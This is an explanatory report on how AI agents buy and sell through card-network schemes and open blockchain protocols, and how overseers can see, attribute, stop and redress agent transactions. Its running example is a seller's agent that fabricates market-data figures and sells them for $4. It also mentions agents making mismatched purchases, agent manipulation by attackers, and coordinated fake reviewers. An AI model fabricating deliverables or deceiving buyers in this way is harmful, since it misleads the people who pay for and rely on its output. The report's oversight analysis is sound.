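# Company platforms and open networks for AI agent transactions: who controls access and what overseers can see

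## What agent transactions are and what oversight of them requires

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person or firm, called its principal, with little step-by-step direction. Some of those actions are now purchases and sales. For example, a shopper's agent orders running shoes, a programmer's agent pays a few cents for a web search, and a data vendor's agent quotes a price, takes the money and sends the file. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes a possible shift from payment instructions that a human initiates to decisions that an agent mediates.

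Agents can trade under two broad arrangements. In a platform-mediated market, one company sets the terms of entry, keeps the records and can remove participants, as Amazon does with the sellers on its site. On a permissionless network, or open network, anyone can trade without a gatekeeper's approval, much as anyone can put up a website. In an early account of this contrast, *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) expected consumers' "assistant agents" to meet businesses' "service agents" either inside "agentic walled gardens" controlled by a few large firms or across an open "web of agents". They wrote that a walled garden could filter out fraudulent sellers and insure buyers against mistakes, while an open web would need other sources of trust and security. Oversight therefore depends on who can stop a harmful agent under each arrangement and how much anyone outside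 a deal can find out about it.

### With and without a human present

Companies use the phrase "agent payment" for two different things. One is assisted checkout, in which the agent searches and fills in forms, and a person decides whether to buy. Mastercard and Danske Bank completed what The Paypers' *Mastercard, Danske Bank complete AI payment* describes as Denmark's first payment made entirely by an AI agent, for a coffee tasting, but the customer had to approve the purchase and confirm it with a passkey, a credential that shows the account holder is there. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes a similar process for ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, in which the user reviews the items and the total, then approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan.

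In a human-absent purchase, the person sets limits and leaves the agent to buy within them. Google launched AP2, an open protocol for agent payments, with more than 60 other companies in September 2025 (Vorniceanu, 2026). AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* provides one mode for human-absent purchases and another for purchases made with the person present. Both modes rely on "mandates", signed digital statements of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay.

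When the user is present, the agent assembles a basket, the merchant signs it, and a trusted screen shows the user its exact contents. The user's signature covers only that basket. When the user is absent, the agent relies on a mandate the user signed in advance, which sets constraints and includes the cryptographic key of the agent that may use it. The agent later finds a basket and signs for it with that key. The merchant and the payment firms then use deterministic code to check that the basket falls within the constraints. If the merchant finds a constraint unresolved, it can return the purchase to the user for approval, as AP2's *Flow Examples* describes.

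So the human consents to a class of purchases rather than to each one, but most fraud controls assume that a customer actively confirms every order. Without that confirmation, merchants have to verify that the agent acts for a real person and that the person properly delegated the authority. The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways* presents this problem as central to the findings of Riskified, a fraud-prevention firm.

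Both company platforms and open networks can let agents transact with or without a person approving each transaction. Bitcoinist's *Coinbase's Base Unveils New Infrastructure For AI-Controlled Crypto Wallets* reports that Base MCP, a tool from the network run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets an AI agent propose transactions on an open network. The user must approve each one in a separate window, and the agent has no access to the keys. For company platforms, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a future in which OpenAI's coding agents use their own payment credentials to buy model access and software services within limits the user sets.

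### How far agents had come by late 2026

Vorniceanu notes that in late 2025 the research firm Forrester wrote that truly autonomous agent payments did not exist. A year later, they exist in two very different forms.

Retail purchases by agents are few and fairly large. Around Black Friday 2026, the fraud-prevention company Accertify found that agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers it studied but made well under 1% of all purchases, according to CoinTurk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Forter, which also sells fraud prevention, counted 115 times as many agent orders on its network over the Thanksgiving weekend as a year before, mostly because there had been so few. Those orders averaged $221, compared with $98 for orders placed by people. The research firm eMarketer forecasts that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from end to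 end in 2026, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what Americans spent online on Cyber Monday alone.

Much larger published figures measure something else. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports Salesforce's prediction that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of global online sales in the same week. Adobe found that visitors who reached US shops from AI services on Cyber Monday were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors. But Adobe counts people who followed a link, and, as etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) points out, its data cannot show how often AI handled the whole purchase. For now, shoppers seem content to complete purchases themselves. More than half of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 6% would let one buy on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers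 but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*.

Machines pay each other very often and in very small amounts. Most of the public evidence concerns x402, an open protocol that lets a web server request payment and a client, often an agent, pay in digital dollars. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on a single network, over 87% of them between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* explains that a developer gives the agent a budget, which it spends on computing power, current web data, programming tools or the output of other models without anyone confirming each payment.

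Agent payments still involve little money. CoinTurk reports that Allium, another data firm, counted 68.3 million agent payments in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, or about five cents each. Such counts are unreliable, though. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) gives 75 million payments worth $24 million for thirty days in July, more than Allium found in the entire quarter.

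### A $4 purchase, layer by layer

Suppose a small trading firm gives its agent a $50 budget and asks for an outlook on lithium prices. The agent finds a seller's agent that nobody at the firm has heard of and pays it $4 for a market-data report. The report is full of tables and price series, but the seller's agent made up the figures. No one at the firm saw the purchase before it went through.

The sum is small but not unusual. Most payments through x402 on its main network are far below $1, although payments above $1 account for 95% of the value, according to TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026).

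This purchase depends on six layers, and a company may run each one or leave it open. In the table, "operator" means whoever runs an agent, whether or not anyone knows their name.

| Layer | Its part in the $4 purchase | Company-run form | Open form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Picks the seller; on the other side, writes the false report | A provider serves the model to account holders | Anyone can download the model |
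| Computer | Runs each agent's software | A cloud company's servers | The operator's own machine |
| Discovery | Brings the seller to the buyer's notice | A platform's catalogue and ranking | A public directory or a link on the web |
| Identity | Gives each side something to check about the other | A verified account | A public registry, such as those under the ERC-8004 standard, or a bare payment address |
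| Payment | Moves the $4 | A card or a platform balance | A stablecoin on a blockchain |
| Dispute handling | Settles whether the buyer gets the $4 back | Card-network or platform rules | Whatever the two sides agreed beforehand, if anything |

The open form of payment uses a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and extend by shared rules, so that no single holder can secretly alter an old entry. Anyone can read every entry on a public blockchain. Base, which carries most of the agent payments described here, is a blockchain that Coinbase operates on top of an older one, Ethereum.

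A wallet is an address on a blockchain, together with the secret key that authorises payments from it, so whoever holds the key controls the money. Anyone can make a wallet in seconds, or make a thousand, without giving a name.

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency. Agents mostly use USDC, which tracks the US dollar and is issued by the company Circle. In the example, 4 USDC would move quickly from the firm's wallet to the seller's, with no bank or card company in between. A post on CUNY Academic Commons describes a real sale like this, in which a payment quote, a transfer of 49 USDC on Base, a confirmation and a download link followed one another within minutes.

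The model layer is easy to overlook because it is furthest from the payment. A provider that serves a model can close a customer's account, but an operator who runs an open model such as DeepSeek or Qwen on their own machines has no account to close. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis suggests that Chinese developers run models this way, which may be why so few of the x402 payments for model output come from China, as iProUP reports.

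Today's big platforms bundle several layers. Rothschild and colleagues thought that intermediaries might keep a role even where agents could deal with one another directly, because intermediaries also supply discovery, validation and remediation. But the layers can be separated, and in most working systems they are. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Mastercard has built its agent payment tool on x402, which is open source and can carry card payments as readily as stablecoin payments. Stripe lets some US customers give a shopping agent a budget in USDC, a stablecoin. When the agent buys something, Stripe's Link wallet issues a virtual card for that one purchase, so the shop receives a card payment.

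Open systems can also have centralised parts. Anyone may use x402, but the payments mostly settle on Coinbase's network in Circle's token, USDC. USDC made up 98.6% of agents' blockchain payments over one year, according to CoinTurk's *Otonom yapay zeka ajanları son 12 ayda blockchain üzerinden 73 milyon dolarlık*. AP2, an open standard, divides a purchase among five roles. Five different firms may fill them, but a single company could fill them all and run an entire closed market on the standard. Calling a system "centralised" or "open" is therefore not very informative without specifying which layer is meant.

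### Seeing, attributing, stopping and redressing

Oversight of an agent consists of four abilities: seeing what it does, attributing its actions to someone, stopping it, and obtaining redress for harm. In an ordinary shop, these abilities come together. The shopkeeper has the receipt and the customer's card details, can bar the customer, and can give a refund. In agent transactions, the abilities are separate, and having one does not guarantee having the others.

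A public record may show a payment without showing who made it. If the trading firm paid in USDC on Base, anyone could look up the amount, the time and the two wallet addresses, but not the names behind them. The ledger would not include the report either, so no one could tell from it that the report's figures were false. Aggregate figures also leave out information. Chainalysis's figure of 138 million is a count of payments and doesn't show how many users there were or how much they spent, as the Turkish news item *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* explains. Chainalysis's breakdown by country covers only the payments it could link to a country.

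On a card network, the situation is nearly reversed. ChatGPT Wallet records what the user authorised at each approval, and the bank knows who its cardholder is. Attribution is therefore good for those inside the network, but a researcher or rival seller sees nothing.

A platform can stop an agent without knowing who is using it. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?* reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its site in September 2026. Amazon did not need to identify any Muse users to do this. The block applied only to Amazon's site, though, and Walmart plans to let Muse in.

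Attribution can even work against redress. Under Target's new terms, a shopper is treated as having authorised whatever an agent buys for them, so the purchase is attributed to the shopper, who bears the loss. American Express, by contrast, covers eligible charges that result from an agent's error, so a cardholder may recover the money even if nobody has traced or stopped whoever was responsible. Who pays for errors matters in practice. When Visa tested 22 AI models as shopping agents, they failed in about 43% of runs, and more than half of the failures involved buying something that did not match the request.

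Good evidence does not provide redress either. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can establish afterwards what the user and each firm saw, but the protocol leaves dispute resolution and the rules for keeping records outside its scope. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that in June 2026 US congressman Bill Foster expressed concern about whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong between two agents.

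### What an overseer would want to do about the $4

The overseer might be the trading firm, a platform, a payment company or a regulator. Besides the payment, any of them would first want to see the seller's listing, the delivered file and, above all, the seller's other sales. A single false report sold for $4 does little harm, but the other sales would show whether the seller is making a business of it by selling ten thousand copies.

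They would then want to link the seller's account or wallet to an operator, and to know whether the twenty other sellers of lithium data are separate parties or the same one under different names. They would also want to know why the figures were false. The operator may have intended to cheat, or may have deployed an unreliable agent and never checked what it sold. The remedy might differ, but the payment record looks the same in both cases.

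Stopping the seller could mean removing its listing, freezing its money, closing its model account or shutting down its computer. Each of these falls to a different company, or to nobody, depending on how the layers are arranged. These measures would also have to last, since an operator who can return under a new name within the hour loses very little. A seller accused by mistake would want a way to contest the decision.

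The last issue is recovering the money. A $4 refund is hardly worth an hour of anyone's time, which gives a dishonest seller a good reason to charge that little. But if the firm's agent traded on the invented prices, the firm could lose thousands of dollars. It would want to know whether it could recover the loss from the seller's operator, from a company that ran one of the layers, or not at all.

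## How company platforms admit, monitor and remove agents

A card network can set conditions for payments at shops it does not own because the banks and payment firms it connects agree to follow its rules. These are the bank that issued the buyer's card (the issuer) and the bank or payment firm that handles the shop's card payments (the acquirer). According to Vorniceanu, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, its scheme for AI agents, on 29 April 2025, and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce a day later. Visa's developer documentation covers the process from an agent's application to the end of its permission to pay.

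### Joining Visa's scheme

A company that wants its agent to pay with customers' Visa cards has to register first. According to Visa's developer guide, the registration request includes the company's legal name, website, city and country, contact email, and either a tax number or details of its acquirer. Visa issues an ID that the company must use whenever it requests payment credentials. The company also joins the Visa Agent Registry Service so that Visa can check the agent's digital signatures.

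The developer then tests the connection with dummy data and passes a certification stage before handling real cards. Visa must approve each step, and setting up the first test connection takes about ten business days.

A small developer can join through an "agent enabler", a company that holds the Visa ID for several developers and manages their registration and certification. The enabler attaches a relationship code to every request, so Visa should be able to tell the developers apart if the enabler labels the requests correctly.

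Registration gives Visa a company to hold responsible for each agent, but does much less to show that the agent shops well. The guide mentions certification programmes and compliance and security requirements, but describes no test of the agent's choices. This gap matters because shopping agents often failed in Visa's own tests. Mastercard also starts by registering and verifying each agent before letting it pay on the network, according to its chief digital officer, Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*.

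### The token and the spending limit

Once Visa has admitted the agent, a user can give it a card. The user types in the card details, and Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute that Visa says only that agent can use. The agent's company keeps a reference to the token and does not need to store the card number. The issuer may ask the user to confirm the request with a one-time code or in a banking app. The user then sets up a passkey on their device. If the setup fails, the agent cannot take purchase instructions from the user unless Visa has approved an exception.

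Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* (2025), a guide for businesses that put an agent on their own website, requires each purchase instruction to include a maximum amount, an expiry time and a description of the purchase. Naming a preferred shop is optional. One of the guide's examples is a request for men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with positive ratings, for no more than $150. Software can easily compare a price with the $150 limit, but that check does not cover whether the shoes are black and well reviewed. Those requirements are in the free-text description.

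When the agent is ready to buy, it asks Visa for credentials for one shop and one amount. Visa plans to compare this request with the user's instruction, which should stop an agent from spending $200 under a $150 limit. It also plans to compare the shop's charge with the agent's request, which should stop a shop from charging $200 after agreeing to $120. For the second comparison, Visa has to match the shop name the agent provides with the shop's identity in the card system. Its product page lists this matching as something that "must be available" rather than as a finished feature.

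### What Visa records and how permission ends

The request for credentials must include the shop's name, country and web address, and the total price. With the earlier instruction, Visa also receives the user's IP address, device type, and the time and result of the user's identity check. Product names and the shop's refund policy are optional. After the payment, the agent sends Visa a confirmation. Visa may therefore know that a firm paid a particular data seller $4 without knowing what the firm bought. The data seller's file does not pass through Visa.

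A user who changes their mind can cancel the instruction, but in Visa's workflow the agent sends the cancellation. This is a problem if the agent is malfunctioning, although the issuer can still refuse a charge. Removing the card from the agent is a broader measure because it stops the agent from using that card at any shop. *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, which links developers to the card networks, describes a function for removing the card.

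The broadest measure would be for Visa to withdraw its approval of the agent, which would affect all of the agent's users at once. Visa's developer guide explains at length how to obtain approval but doesn't describe how Visa would withdraw it. None of these measures reverses a payment that has already gone through.

### Proof that the user agreed

Visa owns its records, but the shop, the bank and the agent's maker may each later need to show that the user agreed to a purchase. Several published protocols standardise that evidence. Google's protocol, AP2, uses the signed mandates described earlier. It also sends a separate payment mandate to the card network and the issuer to show that an agent was involved, according to skills.sh's developer guidance, *ap2-payment-mandate*.

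Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) gives agents and shops a common way to get from product search to checkout. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart and presented it in January 2026, according to AI Central's *The Checkout Wars*. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, an unofficial site, AP2 rather than UCP handles proof of the user's mandate, and one purchase can combine both protocols with a Visa or Mastercard token.

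OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025, together with a checkout inside ChatGPT. In that checkout, Stripe issues a limited-scope token that lets ChatGPT start the payment without seeing the buyer's card details, as Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores* describes. The token's limit shows what ChatGPT was allowed to do, but does not by itself record what the user asked for.

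Mastercard wants to keep both kinds of information. Its framework gives merchants data on the basket's contents, the spending limit and when the permission was valid. Fourez suggests merchants could use this data as an audit trail in disputes. Mastercard has since added an open standard for attaching proof of the user's intent to a transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

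Such records would help most when a customer denies having authorised a purchase, and much less when the customer did authorise it but the goods turn out to be worthless.

### Published rules and private approval

Anyone can read most of these protocols, but a company can still limit who takes part. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell approved agents from other bots, is an example. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* points merchants to the full rules and sample code. Each approved agent has its own signing key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that when an agent visits a shop's website, it signs a message stating whether it wants to browse or buy, and the shop checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

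Visa's *From bot to buyer* calls the protocol "intentionally open". It is open to shops, which can adopt it on top of their existing web systems. Visa has also published the method for checking agents, so an outside developer can write one that signs its messages in the right format. But Visa decides which agents pass, and the shop will not find that agent's key in the registry.

A shop could still serve an agent that Visa has not approved, but many shops may leave the decision to their infrastructure providers. Mastercard's framework lets the content delivery network, the company that delivers a shop's web pages, check agents for the shop. The shop can then accept Mastercard-approved agents and block untrusted traffic without writing any code. The easier it becomes for shops to rely on the networks' lists, the more an agent loses by being missing from them. PYMNTS described control of the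 token layer as the "strategic prize" for Visa and Mastercard, because an agent has to go through that layer before it can pay.

The AI companies' app directories work similarly. Developers connect tools to AI models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic. OpenAI requires ChatGPT apps to use MCP but lists only those it has approved. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's directory for Claude had just over 75 connectors in late 2025, while industry estimates put the number of public MCP servers above 10,000. The difference shows how small a part of an open system a company's directory can cover, but it doesn't measure refusals, since many developers may never have applied.

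Open protocols also leave their inventors with little control. AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* points out that Anthropic released MCP, and Google released Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents to pass work to one another, without any certification or governance duties. Neither company can use its protocol to discipline a harmful user. Companies that want control add it on top of the protocol. For example, Alibaba's platform for business agents, launched in September 2026, uses MCP and has its own central security and audit controls.

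### The $4 report on a card network

In Visa's workflow, the customer picks from the options the agent has found, but the trading firm in the earlier example left that choice to its agent. Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* describes a more similar case, in which a coffee shop's agent finds suppliers of photographs, text and web hosting, and draws up a plan with a budget. Suppose the trading firm uses a card scheme of this kind, with a $50 limit, and the seller of the lithium report accepts cards.

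The payment would pass every check because Mastercard has registered the buying agent, the token is valid, and the $4 charge matches the price and is well within the $50 limit. None of these checks tests whether the figures in the report are true.

The agent registry also covers only the agent that pays, and in this deal the seller's agent made up the figures. The card network treats the seller as a merchant, and merchants join through an acquirer. Mastercard's developer catalogue includes MATCH Pro, a service that helps acquirers spot high-risk merchants before signing a contract with them. It would find little on a new seller with no history. Still, the acquirer should have the seller's business name and bank account on file, which is more than the trading firm would learn from a wallet address alone.

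If the firm discovers the fraud and complains, several companies could act against the seller:

| Who could act | What they could stop | What evidence they would have |
|---|---|---|
| The trading firm | Further purchases by its own agent | The false report |
| The maker of the buying agent | Purchases from this seller by all of its users' agents | Its users' complaints and the agents' logs |
| The card issuer | Payments to the seller from its own cardholders | Its cardholders' disputes |
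| The seller's acquirer | All card payments that it handles for the seller | Disputes and fraud reports about the seller |
| The card network | The seller's use of the network through any acquirer | Payments and disputes from many banks |

None of them could have prevented the first sale on the evidence of the payment. A block could take effect quickly, but only after somebody had noticed the problem and the company had decided to act. Mastercard has a fast channel for fraud reports, Ethoca Alerts, which issuers, acquirers and merchants share. It warns merchants in real time so that they can halt an order or issue a refund. That works well for an honest shop that has received a stolen card number, but here the warning would go to the merchant who sold the false report, and the buyer would already have the file.

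The evidence would have to come from outside the payment system. Someone would need to compare the report's prices with real ones and persuade the acquirer or the network that the seller had cheated rather than made an honest mistake. One complaint about $4 is unlikely to persuade them, but hundreds might, if enough buyers check what they bought and bother to complain.

Visa's developer guides and Fourez's account of Mastercard's framework set no deadline for blocking a seller, no standard of evidence and no route of appeal. A seller can contest individual payment disputes, and Mastercard's catalogue lists one service for handling them and another that protects merchants from losses when they can show that the cardholder committed the fraud. A seller who wins keeps the $4, but getting back a closed merchant account would depend on the acquirer's contract and procedures.

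### How platforms use control over access

Shopping platforms have more direct control than card networks because they own the place where the sale happens. Before Amazon blocked Muse, it sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site. *Payments firms build AI commerce rails, but ecom platforms stay guarded* (Kawale, 2026) reports that platforms in India are also reluctant to let agents in. Payments executives told Kawale that fully autonomous shopping is at least two to three years away, and might never take off if platforms stay closed.

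Their explanation is mainly commercial. Platforms have spent years building recommendation systems that steer shoppers, and an agent with clear instructions ignores the steering. It can also skip impulse purchases and wait for the price to drop. These executives, who spoke anonymously, sell the payment systems that agents would use, so they have an interest in blaming the platforms. Kawale adds that the security risk is real, because attackers can manipulate agents. A platform may well have both motives, and an outsider who sees only that it has blocked an agent cannot tell which one led to the block.

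Amazon has also offered products from shops that never applied to sell on its platform. It launched "Buy for Me" for some US customers in April 2025. The customer pays for another shop's product inside Amazon's app, and Amazon's agent fills in the checkout form on that shop's website. According to AI Central, Amazon copied product data from independent shops without asking them, and owners who objected had to opt out. The service grew from 65,000 products at launch to more than 500,000 by November 2025.

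Angie Chua, who runs Bobo Design Studio, learned that her shop was part of the programme when orders arrived from unfamiliar "buyforme.amazon" email addresses. Amazon's app was offering products she had deleted from her shop, and some listings had AI-generated pictures of things she had never sold. After she posted about it, more than 180 small businesses contacted her with similar complaints.

This case weakens the idea that company control over entry keeps listings accurate. Amazon decided what appeared in its app, yet buyers could still order things that did not exist. The shops' owners, who could have spotted the errors immediately, had no part in that decision.

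AI Central contrasts Amazon's approach with "consent-based" services such as Microsoft's Copilot Checkout, which lets users buy from shops inside Microsoft's chatbot. But the same article reports that Shopify merchants are enrolled in Copilot Checkout automatically and have to opt out, which makes the contrast less sharp. Microsoft does leave the shop as the official seller, though, and it announced the arrangement publicly.

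These decisions matter more when one company runs both the agent and the services around it. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun (2026) writes that Google bundles its Gemini agent with Search and Android, and Meta bundles Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram. Von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, warns that such companies could charge sellers unreasonable commissions or impose unfair terms. This prediction rests on the difficulty of replacing an agent that knows a user's tastes and has access to their bank, email and calendar, whereas users can change chatbots easily.

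### Where the schemes stand in late 2026

The card schemes are in use, but parts of them are unfinished. On its product page, Visa describes Intelligent Commerce as still in development and deployment, and warns that the page shows potential features. Visa has built a single connection that lets businesses accept agent payments from several card networks. Its pilot partners include Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Visa expected to release it more widely during 2026, according to The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments*. Visa's developer tools now cover payments over HTTP 402, the web's "payment required" code, on which x402 is built, so the card networks are moving towards the small machine-to-machine purchases that stablecoins have served so far.

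Merchants face a growing number of standards. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that they will settle into layers, with no single winner. AI companies have started to transfer their protocols to a neutral body, the Agentic AI Foundation. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Interoperability Gets a Neutral Home at Last* (2026) reports that Google transferred Agent2Agent in August 2026, when the foundation had more than 250 members, up from 49 at its launch. Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba contributed their own agent tools in October.

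In November, rival AI companies were reportedly working together on further protocols to let their agents communicate (PYMNTS, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026). Products may take longer, since OpenAI's Samir Ahmed said at a press conference on 1 December that the company wants its personal assistants, called Dots, to be able to talk to one another but is not actively working on it (Exame, *Uma IA pode falar com a outra*, 2026).

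Common protocols would make it easier for users and businesses to switch between companies' agents, but would not require Visa to approve an agent or Amazon to admit one. Under30CEO names the remaining hard problem as identity and permissions, which determine whether a platform admits an agent.

### What the networks disclose about enforcement

Visa's developer guides and Mastercard's description of its framework contain no figures on how many agents the networks have rejected or removed, or how many agent payments customers have disputed. Without such figures, outsiders cannot check how well the monitoring works. A count of removals would be hard to interpret by itself, because a low number could mean the network admits only reliable agents or fails to detect harmful ones. Outsiders would also need to know how many agents applied, how long harmful agents stayed active, and how often the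 network removed agents by mistake.

Mastercard should be able to produce at least some of this. Its tokens identify payments that involve an agent, so it could compare how often customers dispute those payments and ordinary online purchases. That comparison would miss most false reports sold for $4, since a buyer who never checks the figures has no reason to dispute the charge.

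## How open networks let agents trade and who can still stop them

An agent needs Visa's approval to pay through Visa, but it needs only a funded wallet to pay through x402. A seller using x402 needs only a web server and an address where buyers can send the money. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, tells developers that x402 buyers have no accounts or credentials to manage. Coinbase developed the protocol and gave it to the x402 Foundation, which launched in April 2026 with forty member organisations, according to Coinbase. The foundation publishes the specification, and anyone can build on it without applying.

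Agents on open networks still depend on companies to list sellers, submit payments, issue digital dollars, and run the models and servers. Each of these companies can refuse to serve an agent. How much a refusal matters depends on how easily the agent's operator can find a replacement.

### An x402 payment, step by step

If the trading firm bought its $4 lithium report through x402, the purchase would follow the sequence in x402's *Facilitator* and Coinbase's *How it works*:

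1. The firm's agent sends the seller's server an ordinary web request for the report.
2. The server replies with the code "402 Payment Required" and its terms. These include a description of the report, the price, the token and blockchain it accepts, the wallet address to pay and a time limit.
3. The agent's software signs an authorisation and repeats the request with the authorisation attached. No money has moved yet.
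4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks x402 payments and submits them to the blockchain. The facilitator reports whether the authorisation is valid.
5. The server prepares the report.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee, and 4 USDC moves from the firm's wallet to the seller's.
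7. The server sends the report, along with a reference to the completed payment.

The *x402 Reference* from PayAI, another facilitator, lists what the agent signs in step 3: the paying and receiving wallets, the amount, a start and end time, and a random number that prevents anyone from using the authorisation twice. In step 4, the facilitator checks the signature, compares the authorisation with the seller's terms, confirms that the paying wallet holds enough money, and simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.

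The facilitator never holds the money. It cannot raise the price or redirect the payment, because changing the amount or the recipient would invalidate the buyer's signature. A seller can also check and submit payments from its own server, without a facilitator.

This sequence protects the seller better than the buyer. The server releases the report only after the payment settles, so nobody can take the file without paying, but the firm has to pay before it sees what it bought. Coinbase warns buyers that these payments are irreversible, with no chargebacks (the forced refunds available on card networks). A seller who wants to give a refund has to send a new payment to the buyer's wallet.

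The buyer's own software can also make expensive mistakes. If a payment is slow to confirm and the agent signs a new authorisation in the meantime, the buyer may pay twice. When a seller charges by usage, the buyer signs for a maximum amount and has to trust the seller's later report of how much it used.

### What outsiders can see

Only step 6 leaves a public trace, because the other steps take place between private computers. The ledger records the payment's details and the address of the facilitator that submitted it.

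An outsider cannot be certain that a given payment used x402. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce* that the "402" reply happens off the blockchain, and the resulting transfer looks like any other USDC transfer that someone else submits for the payer. To find x402 payments on Base, they searched for transfers of this type submitted by known facilitators. No official register of facilitators exists, so they combined two lists maintained by data services and got 30 facilitators. Their count would miss payments through any facilitator absent from both lists. They also had to distinguish the payer from the facilitator, because the blockchain records the facilitator as the sender of the transaction.

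The buyer and seller can keep better evidence between themselves. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension that makes the server sign its terms when it quotes a price and sign a receipt when it delivers. With both documents, the firm could show that this seller had offered a lithium report for $4 and claimed to have delivered it. Coinbase's toolkit leaves the extension off by default. A seller who plans to cheat is unlikely to turn it on, but a cautious buyer could refuse to deal with sellers who leave it off.

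### Why small payments favour x402

Card fees usually have a fixed part, which makes very small payments uneconomic. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, cite the standard US online rate of the payment company Stripe, 2.9% plus $0.30. For a $0.05 call to a data service, the fee would be:

0.029 × $0.05 + $0.30 = $0.00145 + $0.30 ≈ $0.301

The seller would owe about six times what it charged. On the $4 report, the fee would be about $0.42, or a tenth of the price, which is unattractive but bearable.

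Coinbase charges sellers nothing for the first 1,000 blockchain transactions each month and $0.001 for each one after that, so the fee on the $0.05 call is at most 2%. Coinbase may be subsidizing this service. Ling and colleagues put the network fees for 136.7 million x402 payments on Base at about $355,583, or roughly $0.0026 per payment. If Coinbase's own costs are close to that average, it loses money even on the payments it charges for.

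The comparison is less favourable to x402 when an agent keeps buying from the same seller. The firm could buy $20 of prepaid credit by card and use it for 400 calls at $0.05 each. The $0.88 card fee would come to about a fifth of a cent per call. But the firm would need an account with that seller, and setting one up for every new seller would be tedious. The fee advantage of x402 is therefore greatest for small, one-off purchases from unfamiliar sellers, whom the buyer also has the least reason to trust.

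Even a $0.001 fee is too much for the smallest x402 payments, which can be as low as a hundredth of a cent. One solution is batching, in which the buyer signs a series of vouchers, the seller collects them, and a single blockchain transaction can then cover thousands of payments. Circle offers a similar service that records only the net amounts on the blockchain. Batching lowers costs but takes individual sales off the public record, so if it became common, researchers and regulators would learn less from the ledger. Coinbase removed batching from its standard server toolkit because the software could accept a buyer's payment without paying the seller.

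### Identity and reputation under ERC-8004

An x402 payment gives the buyer no information about whether the seller is any good. ERC-8004, a standard launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, is meant to help agents judge strangers without a company in the middle. It defines three public registries, for identity, reputation and validation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in use, which differs in some details from an earlier text of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*.

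To enter the identity registry, an agent's owner creates a token with a unique number. The token points to a registration file, stored elsewhere, that lists the agent's name, a description of its services and the web addresses where others can reach it. The owner does not have to prove who they are, and the standard includes no function for expelling an agent.

The owner can transfer the token to someone else. Ratings are attached to the token's number, so whoever acquires the token also acquires the agent's history. A firm that checks a seller's excellent reviews may be dealing with somebody who bought the identity last week. The ledger records the transfer, and the registry clears the agent's payment address when it happens, so a careful firm could notice the change. But the firm would see only that the token had moved to another wallet, which could mean that it was sold or that one person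 moved it between their own wallets.

The owner can also replace the model that runs the agent without changing the agent's identity. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, an AI developer called this a big gap because agents can behave very differently depending on the model.

The reputation registry lets clients score an agent and add short labels for what they are scoring, such as uptime. It rejects scores from the agent's owner and operators, but it checks only wallets, so they could still submit scores from a different wallet. Xiong and colleagues found coordinated fake reviewers on all three networks they studied.

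When a client withdraws a score, the registry flags it but never deletes it. An investigator could therefore see that several of a seller's critics withdrew their complaints and ask whether they received refunds or threats. Keeping withdrawn scores is harder on an honest seller whose rival posts a false complaint, because the complaint stays on the record even if the rival withdraws it, though the seller can attach a reply. Ordinary users may never see withdrawn scores, because the standard's function for reading an agent's feedback omits them unless the user's software requests them.

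Most of the evidence for a score is off the blockchain. The reviewer can explain the score in a separate file and post a link to it, along with a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches. But if the file disappears, the hash can't recover it, and the score remains with nothing to support it. The file can include a reference to an x402 payment, which would show that the reviewer's wallet had paid the seller. That reference is optional, so a reviewer can post a score without having bought anything.

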